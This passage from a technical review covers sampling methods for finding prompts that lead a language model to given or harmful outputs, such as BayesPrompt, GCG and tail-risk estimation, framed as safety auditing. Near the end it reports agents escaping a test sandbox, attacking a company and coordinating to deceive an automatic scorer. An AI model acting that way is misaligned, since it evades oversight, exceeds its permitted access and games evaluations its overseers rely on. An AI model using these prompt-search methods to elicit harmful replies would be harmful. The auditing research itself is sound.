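The most detailed evidence comes from a task in which a correct prompt is known to exist. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover 10-token prompts from GPT-2's internal states. For each position, their algorithm adjusts a free vector until the model's state nearly matches the recorded one. It then tries the nearest tokens in order of distance and keeps the first that reproduces the state. The algorithm recovered 66.9 per cent of the prompts exactly with up to 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, and 97.5 per cent with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

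Some vectors matched the recorded state closely but still led to the wrong token. Most errors involved very common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings are so close together that a tiny error in the vector can select a neighbour. For comparison, Słowikowski and Majewski ran an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that tests a real token at every step. It recovered all 100 prompts they tried and took 0.65 seconds per token, against about 18 seconds for their own method at its standard settings.

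An auditor with only a harm score faces a harder problem. The recorded state provides 768 numbers for each position, which together restrict the vector to the neighbourhood of the true token. A harm score is a single number for the whole prompt and leaves 15,359 directions free, so there is no particular reason to expect a point on the constraint surface to be near any prompt.

The continuous density can be designed so that rounding gives the right proportions. *Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) divides the embedding space into one cell per token, containing the vectors closest to that token. It spreads each token's probability over its cell, so a sample that lands in a cell can be read as that token without distorting the distribution. The density jumps at the borders between cells, and a modified HMC changes the particle's momentum there, much as light bends when it enters glass. This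 method uses gradients to sample text correctly, but it does not keep the exact constraint, because its particle moves through cells of positive volume rather than along a surface.

### Whether token embeddings resemble a smooth surface

One possible way around the rounding problem would be to keep the chain on a smooth surface that passes close to all the token embeddings. The chain's points would then never be far from real tokens. Many researchers have assumed that such a surface exists. This is a form of the manifold hypothesis (a manifold is a smooth surface of any dimension).

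*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) tests whether token embeddings lie on a smooth surface, or manifold. This question is only meaningful if the tokens are treated as a sample from some larger space, because any finite set of separate points is trivially a manifold of dimension zero. The test is based on counting the tokens within a radius r of a given token. If points are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius multiplies the count by four, and in a solid it multiplies the count by eight. In general, the count grows as r to the power of the dimension, so a graph of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of the radius is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. Around GPT-2's token for "#", the slope is about 53, so increasing the radius by 1.3 per cent doubles the number of tokens.

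On a manifold that does not bend too sharply, the slope should stay the same as the radius grows, so a statistically significant change counts against the manifold hypothesis at that token. Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, that the tokens come from a "fiber bundle". A long, narrow strip is an example, since it looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional further away. Under this hypothesis, the slope may fall as the radius grows, but it should never rise. They tested for a rise separately at smaller and larger radii, with a significance level of 0.001 throughout.

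The table shows how many tokens failed each test in four open models.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold | Bundle, smaller radii | Bundle, larger radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

These counts amount to little more than one token in a thousand, which is close to what chance could produce. At a significance level of 0.001, an uncorrected test would reject the hypothesis for about 50 of GPT-2's tokens and about 32 of Mistral's even if it were true everywhere. Robinson and colleagues say that the smallest p-values they report account for multiple testing. Even if they did not, the smallest p-value for the manifold test in each model would remain below 0.01 after being multiplied by the number of tokens. This is good evidence that every model has at least one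 irregular token, but the total counts and most of the failures of the looser hypothesis depend on how the correction was made.

Robinson and colleagues also use as evidence the variation in estimated dimension from token to token, since a connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere. At smaller radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens had an estimated dimension of 20 or less, while another quarter had 531 or more. The high estimates need some caution because they can describe only a very narrow range of distances. At the median of 389, the number of tokens within the radius would grow from one to the whole vocabulary while the radius increased by less than 3 per cent.

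A token may fail the test because the space has a sharp point or a pinch there, or because the space is smooth but tightly curved, and the test does not distinguish between these cases. The test is valid only up to a certain radius, which depends on the curvature, and Robinson and colleagues chose this limit by looking at graphs for a random sample of tokens. Some irregular tokens, such as "affect" and "monitor", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, which may partly explain their irregularity. Training also seems to matter, because Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but mostly different irregular tokens.

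The irregularities matter more if they affect what the model writes. Robinson and colleagues give conditions under which they would. Suppose the embeddings have ℓ numbers each, the tokens fit inside a smooth surface of dimension d, and the model reads w tokens at a time. If someone collects m tokens of output, where

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then for almost all transformers the output preserves the shape of the space of prompts, including any irregular points. For Mistral, ℓ and w are both 4,096 and the median estimate of d at smaller radii is 48, so 97 output tokens are enough. Pythia needs 217. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens but reads only 1,024, and Llemma would need 8,193 but reads only 4,096, so neither meets the conditions. All four models meet them if d is estimated from larger radii instead.

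This theorem holds for almost all possible transformers, but it may not hold for a particular trained one. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing irregular tokens will produce less stable answers, but they did not measure any answers. Their estimate of d is the median over all tokens, and a surface containing every token might need a higher dimension.

Robinson and colleagues note that the continuous space around the tokens is ordinary Euclidean space, and a transformer can calculate an output anywhere in it. The test does not reveal a problem with this space. The ellipse in the five-token example would be just as smooth if the tokens were scattered irregularly across the number line. But the test is evidence against a gently curved surface through the tokens that a chain could follow. Even if such a surface existed, it would contain only a finite number of real prompts,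 so a chain on it would still have to round to one of them.

Later work has kept some form of the manifold hypothesis. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) assumes only that each small group of related tokens lies near a smooth surface, which may differ between groups. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the raw embeddings are irregular but proposes that the model's internal states in later layers lie on a smooth manifold. If so, a sampler could move smoothly among these states. An auditor would still need to find a prompt that produces each state, and almost none of the states on a continuous surface would have one.

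### SiMEC

*Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds* (Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues, 2024) explores the continuous preimage of a transformer anyway, using the Singular Metric Equivalence Class algorithm (SiMEC), which moves in directions that leave the output unchanged. An earlier version appeared in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* (2021), which aimed to build the preimage of an interval of outputs by combining SiMEC with SiMExp, an algorithm that moves in directions that change the output.

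If J is the Jacobian at the current input, SiMEC works as follows:

1. Form the matrix JᵀJ, which has one row and one column for each input coordinate.
2. Find its eigenvectors with eigenvalue zero. A very small move along any of these leaves the output unchanged.
3. Pick one of them at random and take a step along it. The default length is one over the square root of the largest eigenvalue.
4. Repeat from the new point.

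Unlike constrained HMC, SiMEC does not pull the point back to the surface after each step. At (2, 0) on the ellipse x² + 4y² = 4, the gradient is (4, 0), so the eigenvalues of JᵀJ are 16 and 0. The default step has length 1/4 and goes straight up or down. A step up reaches (2, 0.25), where the score is 4.25 instead of 4. A second step in either direction raises it to 4.42. Smaller steps reduce this drift but explore more slowly, as Benfenati and colleagues acknowledge.

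The theory behind SiMEC assumes that each layer is a full-rank linear map followed by a smooth activation with a smooth inverse. The inputs that the algorithm can reach from a starting point then form a smooth, connected surface. Transformers do not meet these assumptions, although Benfenati and colleagues state that they do because their components are smooth. GELU has no inverse, because it falls slightly below zero and then rises back towards it as its input becomes more negative, so different inputs can give the same value. Attention is not a linear map followed by an activation either. For a single score, Sard's theorem still shows that the inputs producing a given value form a smooth surface for almost every value. An algorithm can therefore still follow directions that keep the score constant, but the paper's guarantees do not carry over directly. Even where the guarantees hold, SiMEC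 stays within the connected piece of the preimage that contains its starting point.

The number of operations needed to find the eigenvectors grows as the cube of the number of input coordinates. For 20 tokens of 768 numbers each, the cube is 3.6 trillion. For the earlier 100-token prompt with 409,600 coordinates, it is about 7 × 10¹⁶ for every step. When there is only one output, this computation is unnecessary, because the projection formula in constrained HMC needs only the gradient to find a direction that preserves the output.

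Benfenati and colleagues first tried SiMEC on a small vision transformer that classifies handwritten digits, where the inputs are continuous. SiMEC took an average of 339 seconds to run 1,000 steps from one image. In the same time, a simple method that made random changes and checked the label produced up to 36,000 images, but nearly all were pure noise or a single flat colour. After the researchers removed images with very little variation in colour, an average of 19 of these remained, compared with all 1,000 of SiMEC's. This comparison somewhat overstates SiMEC's advantage, because neighbouring images on its path are only one small step apart and so are far from independent.

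For text, the researchers used BERT, an older language model that can classify sentences or fill in missing words. A run of 1,000 steps averaged 7,089 seconds, nearly two hours, per sentence. In the hate-speech experiment, they started from eight sentences written by ChatGPT and used the algorithm to change the embeddings of selected tokens. To turn the results back into words, they limited the altered vectors to the range of the original embeddings, then passed them to a version of BERT that fills in missing words. They took its five best suggestions for each altered token, inserted these into the original sentence and classified the new sentences.

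Some of the new sentences received a different label from the original, although SiMEC is meant to keep the output the same. The probability of the original label stayed roughly constant along SiMEC's path and was higher than for SiMExp, which deliberately changes the output, so the decoded sentences kept some of what the algorithm had preserved. The experiment doesn't show why the labels changed. The point may have drifted off the surface before decoding, or the limits on the vectors and the choice of real words may have moved it. Eight starting sentences are also too few to estimate reliably how often such changes would happen in general.

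Even with continuous inputs, SiMEC explores a preimage without sampling from a known distribution. It has no base density or co-area weight, and it accepts every step. Its step length depends on its position, so it often cannot undo a move. On the ellipse, the step from (2, 0) has length 0.25, but a step from the new point has length 0.22 and cannot lead back. The direction of each step is also partly arbitrary. With 15,360 coordinates and one output, 15,359 independent directions have eigenvalue zero. Infinitely many sets of eigenvectors describe these directions equally well, and the set from which SiMEC draws a direction depends on the software that computes it.

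Once someone has checked their outputs, the images and sentences that SiMEC returns can show that a model treats certain inputs alike, but their proportions do not show how common each kind is. SiMEC would become a proper sampler, very similar to the random walk of Zappa and colleagues, if it chose a random direction from a normal distribution, projected back to the surface, and added a reversibility check and an acceptance rule. Applied to a language model, it would still return vectors that cannot be typed as text.

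## Sampling prompts directly as token sequences

A sampler can avoid the rounding problem by giving up the constraint surface and moving straight from one token string to another. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, do this to find prompts that lead a language model to a chosen answer. For a prompt q and an answer a, their target distribution is

π(q) ∝ P(q) × P(a | q).

P(q) is the probability that a language model would write the prompt q, and P(a | q) is the probability that the model would reply to q with the answer a. By Bayes' rule, π is the posterior distribution of the prompt given the answer. The prior, P(q), is the base density. To sample from π, a Markov chain repeatedly edits a prompt, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each edit.

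This target is softer than a preimage, because π gives some weight to every prompt that could produce the answer. A prompt that produces the answer 1 per cent of the time has one hundredth of the weight of an equally natural prompt that always does.

### One edit to a three-word prompt

Suppose the answer is "Paris", the chain's current prompt is "capital of France", and the algorithm has picked the middle word to replace. A forward language model, which predicts each word from the words before it, proposes "near". The table gives invented probabilities for the current and proposed prompts.

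| Probability of | capital of France | capital near France |
|---|---|---|
| the middle word, given "capital" | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| "France", given the first two words | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Paris", given the whole prompt | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first word is the same in both prompts, so its probability cancels. Multiplying down each column gives 0.02 and 0.00002, so the new prompt has one thousandth of the old one's weight. But the model is also 50 times less likely to propose "near" than to propose "of" on the way back, so the rule multiplies by 50, which makes the chance of acceptance 0.001 × 50, or 5 per cent. The rule would always accept the reverse edit. Without the factor of 50, "capital near France" would appear 50 times too rarely in the long run.

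The probability of the middle word appears in both the target and the proposal, so it cancels out. The result depends only on how well the rest of the prompt and the answer follow from the new word, so the comparison is between 0.02 × 0.1 and 0.05 × 0.8.

### Why convergence is easy to prove and speed is not

If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them. Language models normally give every token a positive probability, so a series of replacements can turn any prompt into any other. Rejections let the chain stay where it is, which prevents it from cycling at fixed intervals, and the acceptance rule preserves π. The chain therefore converges to π from any starting prompt. The proof needs none of the conditions on surfaces that constrained HMC requires. *Exposing the Implicit Energy Networks behind Masked Language Models via Metropolis--Hastings* (2021) relies on the same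 observation about positive probabilities.

Insertions and deletions complicate the argument a little, because they let prompts grow without limit. BayesPrompt's printed formula for P(q) multiplies the probabilities of the tokens but has no factor for the prompt ending there. The probabilities of all prompts of a given length therefore sum to one, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. A maximum length or an explicit end marker would fix this.

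The proof does not establish how long convergence takes. For example, a two-state chain that switches with probability one in a billion at each step will converge to an even split between the states, but there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it will not have moved at all after a million steps.

Sana, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Mixing Times of Glauber Dynamics on Masked Language Models*, studied speed on real token strings. Their chain picks a position at random, hides the token there and draws a replacement from BERT's predictions at a temperature τ, where higher values make the draw more random. One of their theorems guarantees fast mixing if tokens influence each other weakly enough. For each position, it adds up the most that changing each other token could shift the prediction there. If the largest of these totals, α, is below 1, a string of n tokens comes within an error ε of its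 long-run distribution in at most

n/(1 − α) × (ln n + ln(1/ε)) steps.

BERT appears to meet this condition only at temperatures above 10, far higher than those at which it writes coherent text.

Another theorem covers traps, which are groups of strings that a chain rarely leaves. If every way out replaces the best-scoring token at some position with one that scores at least Δ lower, the chance of leaving in one step is at most the vocabulary size times e^(−Δ/τ). At a temperature of 1, Sana and colleagues ran 30 chains of 10,000 steps and found 17 traps, which lasted 671 steps on average. The longest, a string of 15 full stops, lasted 4,950 steps. The theorem's lower bound on the mixing time for that trap was 0.014 steps, so the theorem explains how traps arise but doesn't usefully predict how long they last.

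These chains were not sampling a posterior over prompts, and BERT's predictions at different positions are not even consistent with a single distribution over strings. But a prompt posterior also gives higher probability to words that fit together, so chains sampling it may well get stuck in similar ways.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, warn that a poor starting string or proposal can make the number of steps grow exponentially, especially when strings are long. To avoid this when sampling a model's outputs, they build each string in blocks, running a short chain after adding each block so that the next chain starts from a reasonable string. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) repeats the warning and uses the same method.

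### BayesPrompt's moves and results

Nando Tezoh and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about one billion parameters, and NQ-Open, a collection of factual questions with short answers. They trained one copy of the model further on the questions and answers in normal order, and another on the same text with its tokens reversed, so that the second could start from an answer and write a question backwards. This reverse model supplied the starting prompt for each chain.

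Each step of the chain uses one of three types of move. The last column gives the probability of a particular edit to a prompt of n tokens, given the type of move.

| Move | How often | Probability of a particular edit |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a token | 60% | 1/n × the new token's probability |
| Insert a token | 20% | 1/(n + 1) × the new token's probability |
| Delete a token | 20% | 1/n |

A replacement move can also change two tokens at once. The new token comes either from the forward model, which uses the words to its left, or from the reverse model, which uses the answer and the words to its right. Insertions and deletions undo each other. Deleting a given token from a ten-token prompt has probability 1/10, and putting it back has probability 1/10 times the token's probability, so the factors of 1/10 cancel.

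The main comparison covered 371 question–answer pairs and three optimisers. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients to choose promising token replacements and keeps the best one. GCG-Reg adds the prior to GCG's objective. GD-PEZ adjusts continuous vectors and repeatedly rounds them to real tokens. Each optimiser began with a random string of ten tokens. The researchers measured confidence, P(a | q), and fluency, P(q), and compared both with the values for the original questions.

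GCG's prompts gave much higher confidence than the original questions, while GCG-Reg and GD-PEZ roughly matched them. All three produced far less fluent prompts. The sampler's prompts were the most fluent and gave slightly lower confidence than the original questions. An AI judge chose the sampler's prompt as the most plausible question for the answer in 329 of the 371 cases.

The 329 wins in the main comparison overstate the benefit of sampling, because much of the sampler's lead came from starting with a readable question while the optimisers started with random tokens. When GCG-Reg also started from the reverse model's questions, its fluency improved greatly and its results became broadly comparable with the sampler's, although the sampler stayed somewhat closer to the original questions on both measures.

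### Where pseudoprompts come from

Nando Tezoh and colleagues define a pseudoprompt as a prompt that produces the answer with at least as much confidence as the original question but has almost no fluency. They attribute pseudoprompts to optimising without a prior. Suppose an unreadable string produces the answer with probability 0.99 and has a prior probability of 10⁻⁶⁰, while an ordinary question produces it with probability 0.3 and has a prior probability of 10⁻¹⁵. Maximising P(a | q) alone selects the unreadable string, although the question's posterior probability is about 3 × 10⁴⁴ times higher.

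This explains why plain GCG doesn't favour readable prompts, but the experiment shows that adding the prior is not enough. From a random start, GCG-Reg's prompt for the answer "Roger Federer" was "pua Federawre yakkenpreuddel". Its objective included the prior, so the search must have failed to reach the readable prompts that score better on that objective. One likely reason is that a gibberish string usually remains gibberish when a single token changes. The sampler also changes only one or two tokens at a time, and Nando Tezoh and colleagues started it from readable questions so that it wouldn't need many steps to get away from an untypical string. Their results therefore don't show that it could find readable prompts from a random start.

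The prior also leaves pseudoprompts in the preimage but makes them very unlikely to be sampled. This suits someone who wants to know which ordinary questions lead to an answer, but not an auditor worried about attackers.

### How much of a preimage the samples cover

BayesPrompt keeps only the last prompt from each chain. That prompt is a valid sample if the chain has converged, and running many chains for one answer would give many independent samples. But the published comparison uses one prompt per answer, so it has only one sample from each of 371 distributions. One prompt is not enough to show what kinds of question lead to an answer or how common each kind is.

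Many of the sampled prompts also fail to produce the target answer. Among 13 examples in the paper, only two of what seem to be the model's replies match the target. For the target "Houston, Texas", the sampler returned a garbled question about a crowd in a park, and the reply was "the park's central grassy area". For 2003, the year LeBron James began playing in the NBA, it returned a question about a television series, and the reply was "2009–10 season".

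Such prompts can be valid samples from π. There are many ways to ask when something happened, and if each occasionally produces "2003", together they may have more probability than the few questions that reliably produce it. But if the model always gives its most likely answer, prompts that only occasionally produce "2003" are outside the preimage. To recover the preimage, an auditor could discard every prompt whose most likely answer isn't "2003" and weight the rest by 1/P(a | q). This would leave weights proportional to P(q) alone, but with only two useful prompts in 13, most of the computation would be wasted.

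The evidence for convergence is weak. Nando Tezoh and colleagues plot the average of −log P(a, q) over the 371 questions as the chains run, once with forward proposals and once with reverse proposals. The two curves reach the same level, and the researchers conclude that the sampler mixes well. But both sets of chains start from the reverse model's questions, so this doesn't show that chains with widely separated starting points would converge. Two chains could also have the same average probability while sampling completely different prompts. Comparing several chains for the same answer would be a better test.

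The chains accept only about 2 per cent of proposed edits. Nando Tezoh and colleagues take this as a sign that the chains begin in regions of high probability and make precise local changes, but a trapped chain would also accept few edits. At that rate, changing all ten tokens of a prompt once would take at least 250 proposals, even if every accepted edit replaced two tokens.

The model was small, and the targets were harmless trivia, which do not test how safety training affects sampling. Safety training can make a model refuse whole classes of request, which might divide the useful prompts into groups that are hard to move between.

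### Earlier samplers of prompts

Several papers before BayesPrompt treat prompt learning itself as a sampling problem, although BayesPrompt states that its authors knew of none. *Reprompting* (2023) searches for worked examples of reasoning to include in a prompt, and presents the search as sampling from a joint distribution by redrawing one example at a time. In 2024, Wu and Hilton ran their Metropolis–Hastings walk over token strings with a target distribution of similar form, although their aim was to estimate a probability rather than to find a useful prompt.

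In *Textual Bayes*, Ross, Vouitsis and colleagues (2025) sampled a posterior over prompts given a small set of questions and answers. They argue that swapping random words would rarely change a prompt's meaning and would never converge in practice. In their method, a language model rewrites the prompt at each step, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects the new version. They acknowledge that their approximations make the samples deviate from the true posterior.

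The closest match is *BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026), which appeared a month before BayesPrompt. Its target is the prior times the probability of several example answers, and its chain uses gradients to replace one token at a time. BayesPrompt adds the combination of a reverse model and edits that change the prompt's length.

Zhou and Ou also show that a sampler can get stuck at a readable starting point. They gave a model the last line of a four-line poem by Li Bai and used the sampler to fill in the third line, starting from the poem's first line, which a language model had suggested. The correct third line fits better, but reaching it means replacing several tokens and passing through strings that make little sense. A single chain never left the first line in 4,000 iterations.

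They then ran nine chains at temperatures from 1 to 2. With U = −log π, a chain at temperature T samples from a distribution proportional to exp(−U/T), so a hotter chain accepts poor strings more readily. Neighbouring chains sometimes swap strings, with probability

min{1, exp[(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)(U₁ − U₂)]}.

For example, suppose the chains at temperatures 1 and 2 hold strings with U = 40 and U = 38. They always swap, because the swap moves the better string to the colder chain. The reverse swap has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37 per cent. With all nine chains running, the coldest found the correct line. This is only one test with a known answer, but it shows that tempering can help a text sampler escape a trap, much as Wang and Han's relaxed chains help a sampler cross between separate surfaces.

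More probable prompts do not always perform better. On a benchmark of 24 tasks, Zhou and Ou used their chains as an optimiser, keeping the prompt with the lowest U for each task. Average accuracy rose from 60.0 to 63.2 per cent. On one task, however, U fell from 324 to 147 while accuracy dropped from 81 to 49 per cent, probably because the prompt overfitted the six examples that defined the target. An auditor who defined a failure by a few examples could have the same problem.

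### Measured convergence under grammar constraints

The best measurements of convergence on token strings come from a method that samples outputs rather than prompts. In *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) wanted to generate text that obeys a formal grammar, such as the rules of a programming language, while keeping the model's relative probabilities for the valid strings. Discarding invalid outputs is slow because valid ones can be rare; in one of their tasks, only two of 500 samples were valid. The usual alternative, constrained decoding, blocks invalid tokens during generation. This makes every output valid but gets the proportions wrong, because the model may generate an opening that has few good continuations.

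Their chain starts with an output from constrained decoding. At each step, it cuts the string, uses constrained decoding to write a new ending, and applies the Metropolis–Hastings rule. They compared three ways of choosing where to cut: uniformly at random, with a preference for places where the model was uncertain, and always at the beginning, which replaces the whole string.

They ran each version 100 times on 36 tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They measured the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. After ten steps, random cuts had reduced the error of constrained decoding by a factor of 2.1 on average, and cuts at uncertain places by a factor of 2.4. Restarting from scratch reduced it by a factor of 5.1, even though that version reuses nothing from the current string.

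This suggests an alternative to BayesPrompt's small edits. Its reverse model can already write a whole question from an answer, so a chain could propose a fresh question q′ at every step and accept it with probability min{1, w(q′)/w(q)}, where

w(q) = P(q) P(a | q) / P_rev(q | a)

and P_rev(q | a) is the probability that the reverse model writes q. Such a chain would not have to pass through nonsensical intermediate prompts. It would work badly, though, if the reverse model hardly ever wrote some of the prompts that π favours.

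The grammar results are also limited evidence of convergence. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues estimated the error using only strings that appeared in their runs, so a group of valid strings that no chain reached would not add to the estimate. Their proof also requires that the chain be able to generate any valid string from scratch, but their listed decoding settings restrict each draw to the most likely tokens that together hold 90 per cent of the probability, which would make some valid strings impossible to generate.

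They also used the samples to test software, by feeding them to a program that mutates inputs in search of bugs. For a database engine, tests that started from constrained decoding's inputs covered 28.3 per cent of the code's branches. Ten steps of the chain raised this to 32.4 per cent with full restarts, 32.9 per cent with random cuts and 33.7 per cent with cuts at uncertain places. Full restarts matched the target distribution best but covered the least code of the three, although the differences were small. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that cutting at uncertain places may be better at producing variants of the same output, which would help to cover more of the code.

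## Whether a deployed system can be mapped

BayesPrompt sampled short prompts for a small model whose weights the researchers had, and each chain targeted a fixed answer. A deployed assistant draws its replies at random, holds long conversations and uses tools, and someone has to judge whether a reply is harmful. A sampler like constrained HMC needs four things from the system it maps: gradients of the output with respect to the input, an input space that stays fixed while the chain runs, an output that depends only on the input, and a differentiable definition of harm. A simulated vehicle can provide all four, but each is hard to get from a deployed assistant.

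| Requirement | Simulated vehicle | Deployed assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Available if the simulator is differentiable | Discrete tokens and tools block them, and outsiders lack the weights |
| Fixed input space | A set number of disturbances per run | Conversations of any length, in which later messages depend on earlier replies |
| Deterministic output | Yes, if all the noise counts as input | No, the reply varies from run to run |
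| Differentiable harm | Distance to a collision | A judge's verdict on a text |

### Failures of simulated vehicles

Ordinary HMC has already sampled the failures of small control systems. Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023), in *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, tested a lunar lander, a controller for a car approaching a pedestrian, and a neural network that balances a pendulum. The inputs were disturbances at each moment, such as a push on the pendulum or an error in the car's sensors, and their base density was Gaussian. The disturbances were the only source of randomness, so each simulation was a deterministic function of them, and software could differentiate it through both the physics and the controller.

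A bare verdict of "crashed" or "did not crash" has no useful gradient. Delecki and colleagues therefore used the distance to failure, Δ, which for the car is the gap between it and the pedestrian, and sampled from a density proportional to

p(x) × exp(−Δ(x)²/(2ε)),

where p is the base density and Δ is zero for any failure. With ε = 0.01, a near miss at a distance of 0.1 keeps 61 per cent of the weight that an equally probable failure would have, and a miss at 0.5 keeps about four millionths.

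| System | Failures among HMC samples | Failures among random samples | HMC time | Random sampling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 98% | 0.3% | 22 min | 2 min |
| Car | 78% | 0.05% | 40 min | 3 min |
| Lander | 16% | 0.003% | 375 min | 13 min |

HMC found more failures per second on all three systems, even though each sample took longer. In its samples, the pendulum fell in one direction under much more probable disturbances than in the other, which suggests the controller was weaker on that side.

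The lander's failures fell into several isolated groups. Delecki and colleagues ran an optimiser to pick a starting point for each of 30 chains, so the share of samples in each group may partly reflect where the chains began. In some of the sampled car collisions, the car had already stopped and the pedestrian walked into it. The distance between them was zero, but an engineer might not count this as a failure of the car.

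*RADIUM* (Dawson, Parashar and Fan, 2024) extends gradient-based failure sampling to robots that use a camera. It uses differentiable rendering, which calculates how each pixel changes as the scene changes. The algorithm alternates between sampling failures and repairing the controller, because each repair makes the previous sample out of date. Retraining an assistant would likewise make any map of its harmful prompts out of date.

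Gradients help but are not essential. Dawson and colleagues also provide a version without them, which needed up to twice as many iterations. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) treats the system as a black box and trains a generative model to propose disturbances that lead to failure. Both methods need a simulator and a numerical measure of how close each run came to failing.

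### What an assistant lacks

In a language model, gradients can be computed from the prompt's embeddings through to the probabilities of the next token. They stop there because the model then draws a single token and continues from it. A very small change in the embeddings usually leaves that token the same, but occasionally switches it to another. Tools also block gradients, since no derivative connects the results of a web search to the embeddings of the request. An outsider who can only send messages and read replies has no access to gradients.

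The input is also hard to define. A five-second run of the pendulum has 50 disturbances, one for each tenth of a second, and the sampler can set them all in advance. In a conversation, the user's third message usually depends on the assistant's second reply, so an auditor would have to sample rules for how a user responds, or rely on a simulated user. Web pages and files that the assistant reads are also inputs, and they can change between runs.

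Some failures involve more than one conversation. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents escaped the sandbox of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. The input that led to this failure would have to include all the agents' instructions, their messages to one another and the state of the network.

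Harm has no formula, so researchers use a judge, usually another language model, to score each reply. An auditor could differentiate the judge's internal score, but the sampler would then target any reply that the judge scores as harmful, including harmless replies scored wrongly. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the judge flags all of these but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. About 91 per cent of the flagged replies would be false alarms.

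The same weakness affects methods with formal guarantees. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (2026) presents a way to keep a generative model's outputs inside a set that a chosen function defines as safe. In preliminary experiments, the guarantee held but the intended safety property failed, because the function poorly represented actual safety.

### A probability of harm for each prompt

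Suppose an assistant gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt once in 10,000 times. An auditor who tries the prompt once will almost certainly call it safe, while one who tries it 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of seeing a harmful reply. With random outputs there is no sharp set of unsafe prompts. Each prompt c instead has a probability of harm,

Q(c) = Pr[h(x, c) = 1] for a reply x that the model draws in response to c,

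where h is 1 if the judge considers the reply harmful and 0 otherwise. An auditor can still define a set by choosing a threshold for Q, but the model does not determine what the threshold should be. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the prompt above counts as safe, although a million uses would produce about 100 harmful replies.

Treating the random numbers behind each draw as extra inputs, as Dawson and colleagues do for robots, would make the set of inputs sharply defined again, with each member a prompt paired with a list of random numbers. But the reply jumps as those numbers change, so a gradient-based sampler still could not use them.

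In the continuous space of embeddings, sampling replies at random makes the problem smoother than always picking the most likely token. Q is the total probability of the harmful replies, and in an ordinary transformer those probabilities vary smoothly with the embeddings. The embeddings with Q = 0.01 could therefore form a smooth constraint surface, provided the judge's verdict on each reply does not depend on the embeddings. A sampling rule that discards unlikely tokens could reintroduce jumps in Q.

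The difficulty is computing Q. Estimating a probability of 0.01 to constrained HMC's usual nine decimal places would take about 10¹⁶ replies, and the chain would need a new estimate at every iteration of every step. The gradient of Q is the average of h(x, c) ∇log p(x | c) over the model's replies, where p(x | c) is the probability of reply x. When the probability of harm is one in 10,000, only one reply in 10,000 contributes to that average.

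A sampler could avoid these calculations by drawing pairs of prompts and replies from

π(c, x) ∝ P(c) p(x | c) h(x, c),

where P(c) is the base density. This is BayesPrompt's target with any harmful reply in place of one chosen answer. Prompts then appear in proportion to P(c) Q(c). A prompt that is a thousand times as common as another, but has a hundredth of its probability of harm, appears ten times as often. This target needs no threshold, but it calls for a token sampler like BayesPrompt's and not for constrained HMC.

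### Ten thousand replies to each question

The best measurements of Q come from Angell, Singhal and colleagues' *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (ICML 2026). They gave five open-weight models 313 harmful queries, without any tricks to get round safety training. For each query they generated one "greedy" reply, which always uses the most likely token, and then 10,000 random ones. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and replies scoring 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

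| Model | Queries with a harmful greedy reply | Queries with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 per cent is five queries out of 313. With few replies per query, this model gave harmful replies to fewer queries than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 replies per query it gave them to more. A test with one reply per query can therefore mislead a buyer who is comparing models.

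These figures are sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, 63 per cent of queries would have at least one flagged reply even for a perfectly safe model. The result for Olmo-3-7B implies that, if the judge made such mistakes equally often for every model, they could account for at most 17.9 per cent of queries, far below the figures for the Llama and Qwen models. But the judge may make more mistakes on some models' refusals than on others'.

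Generating 10,000 replies per query takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling, drawing replies from a version of the model steered towards unsafe answers. This method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 replies from plain sampling would contain no harmful ones 95 per cent of the time. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts in reply to harmless questions, and its advantage was larger for rarer behaviour.

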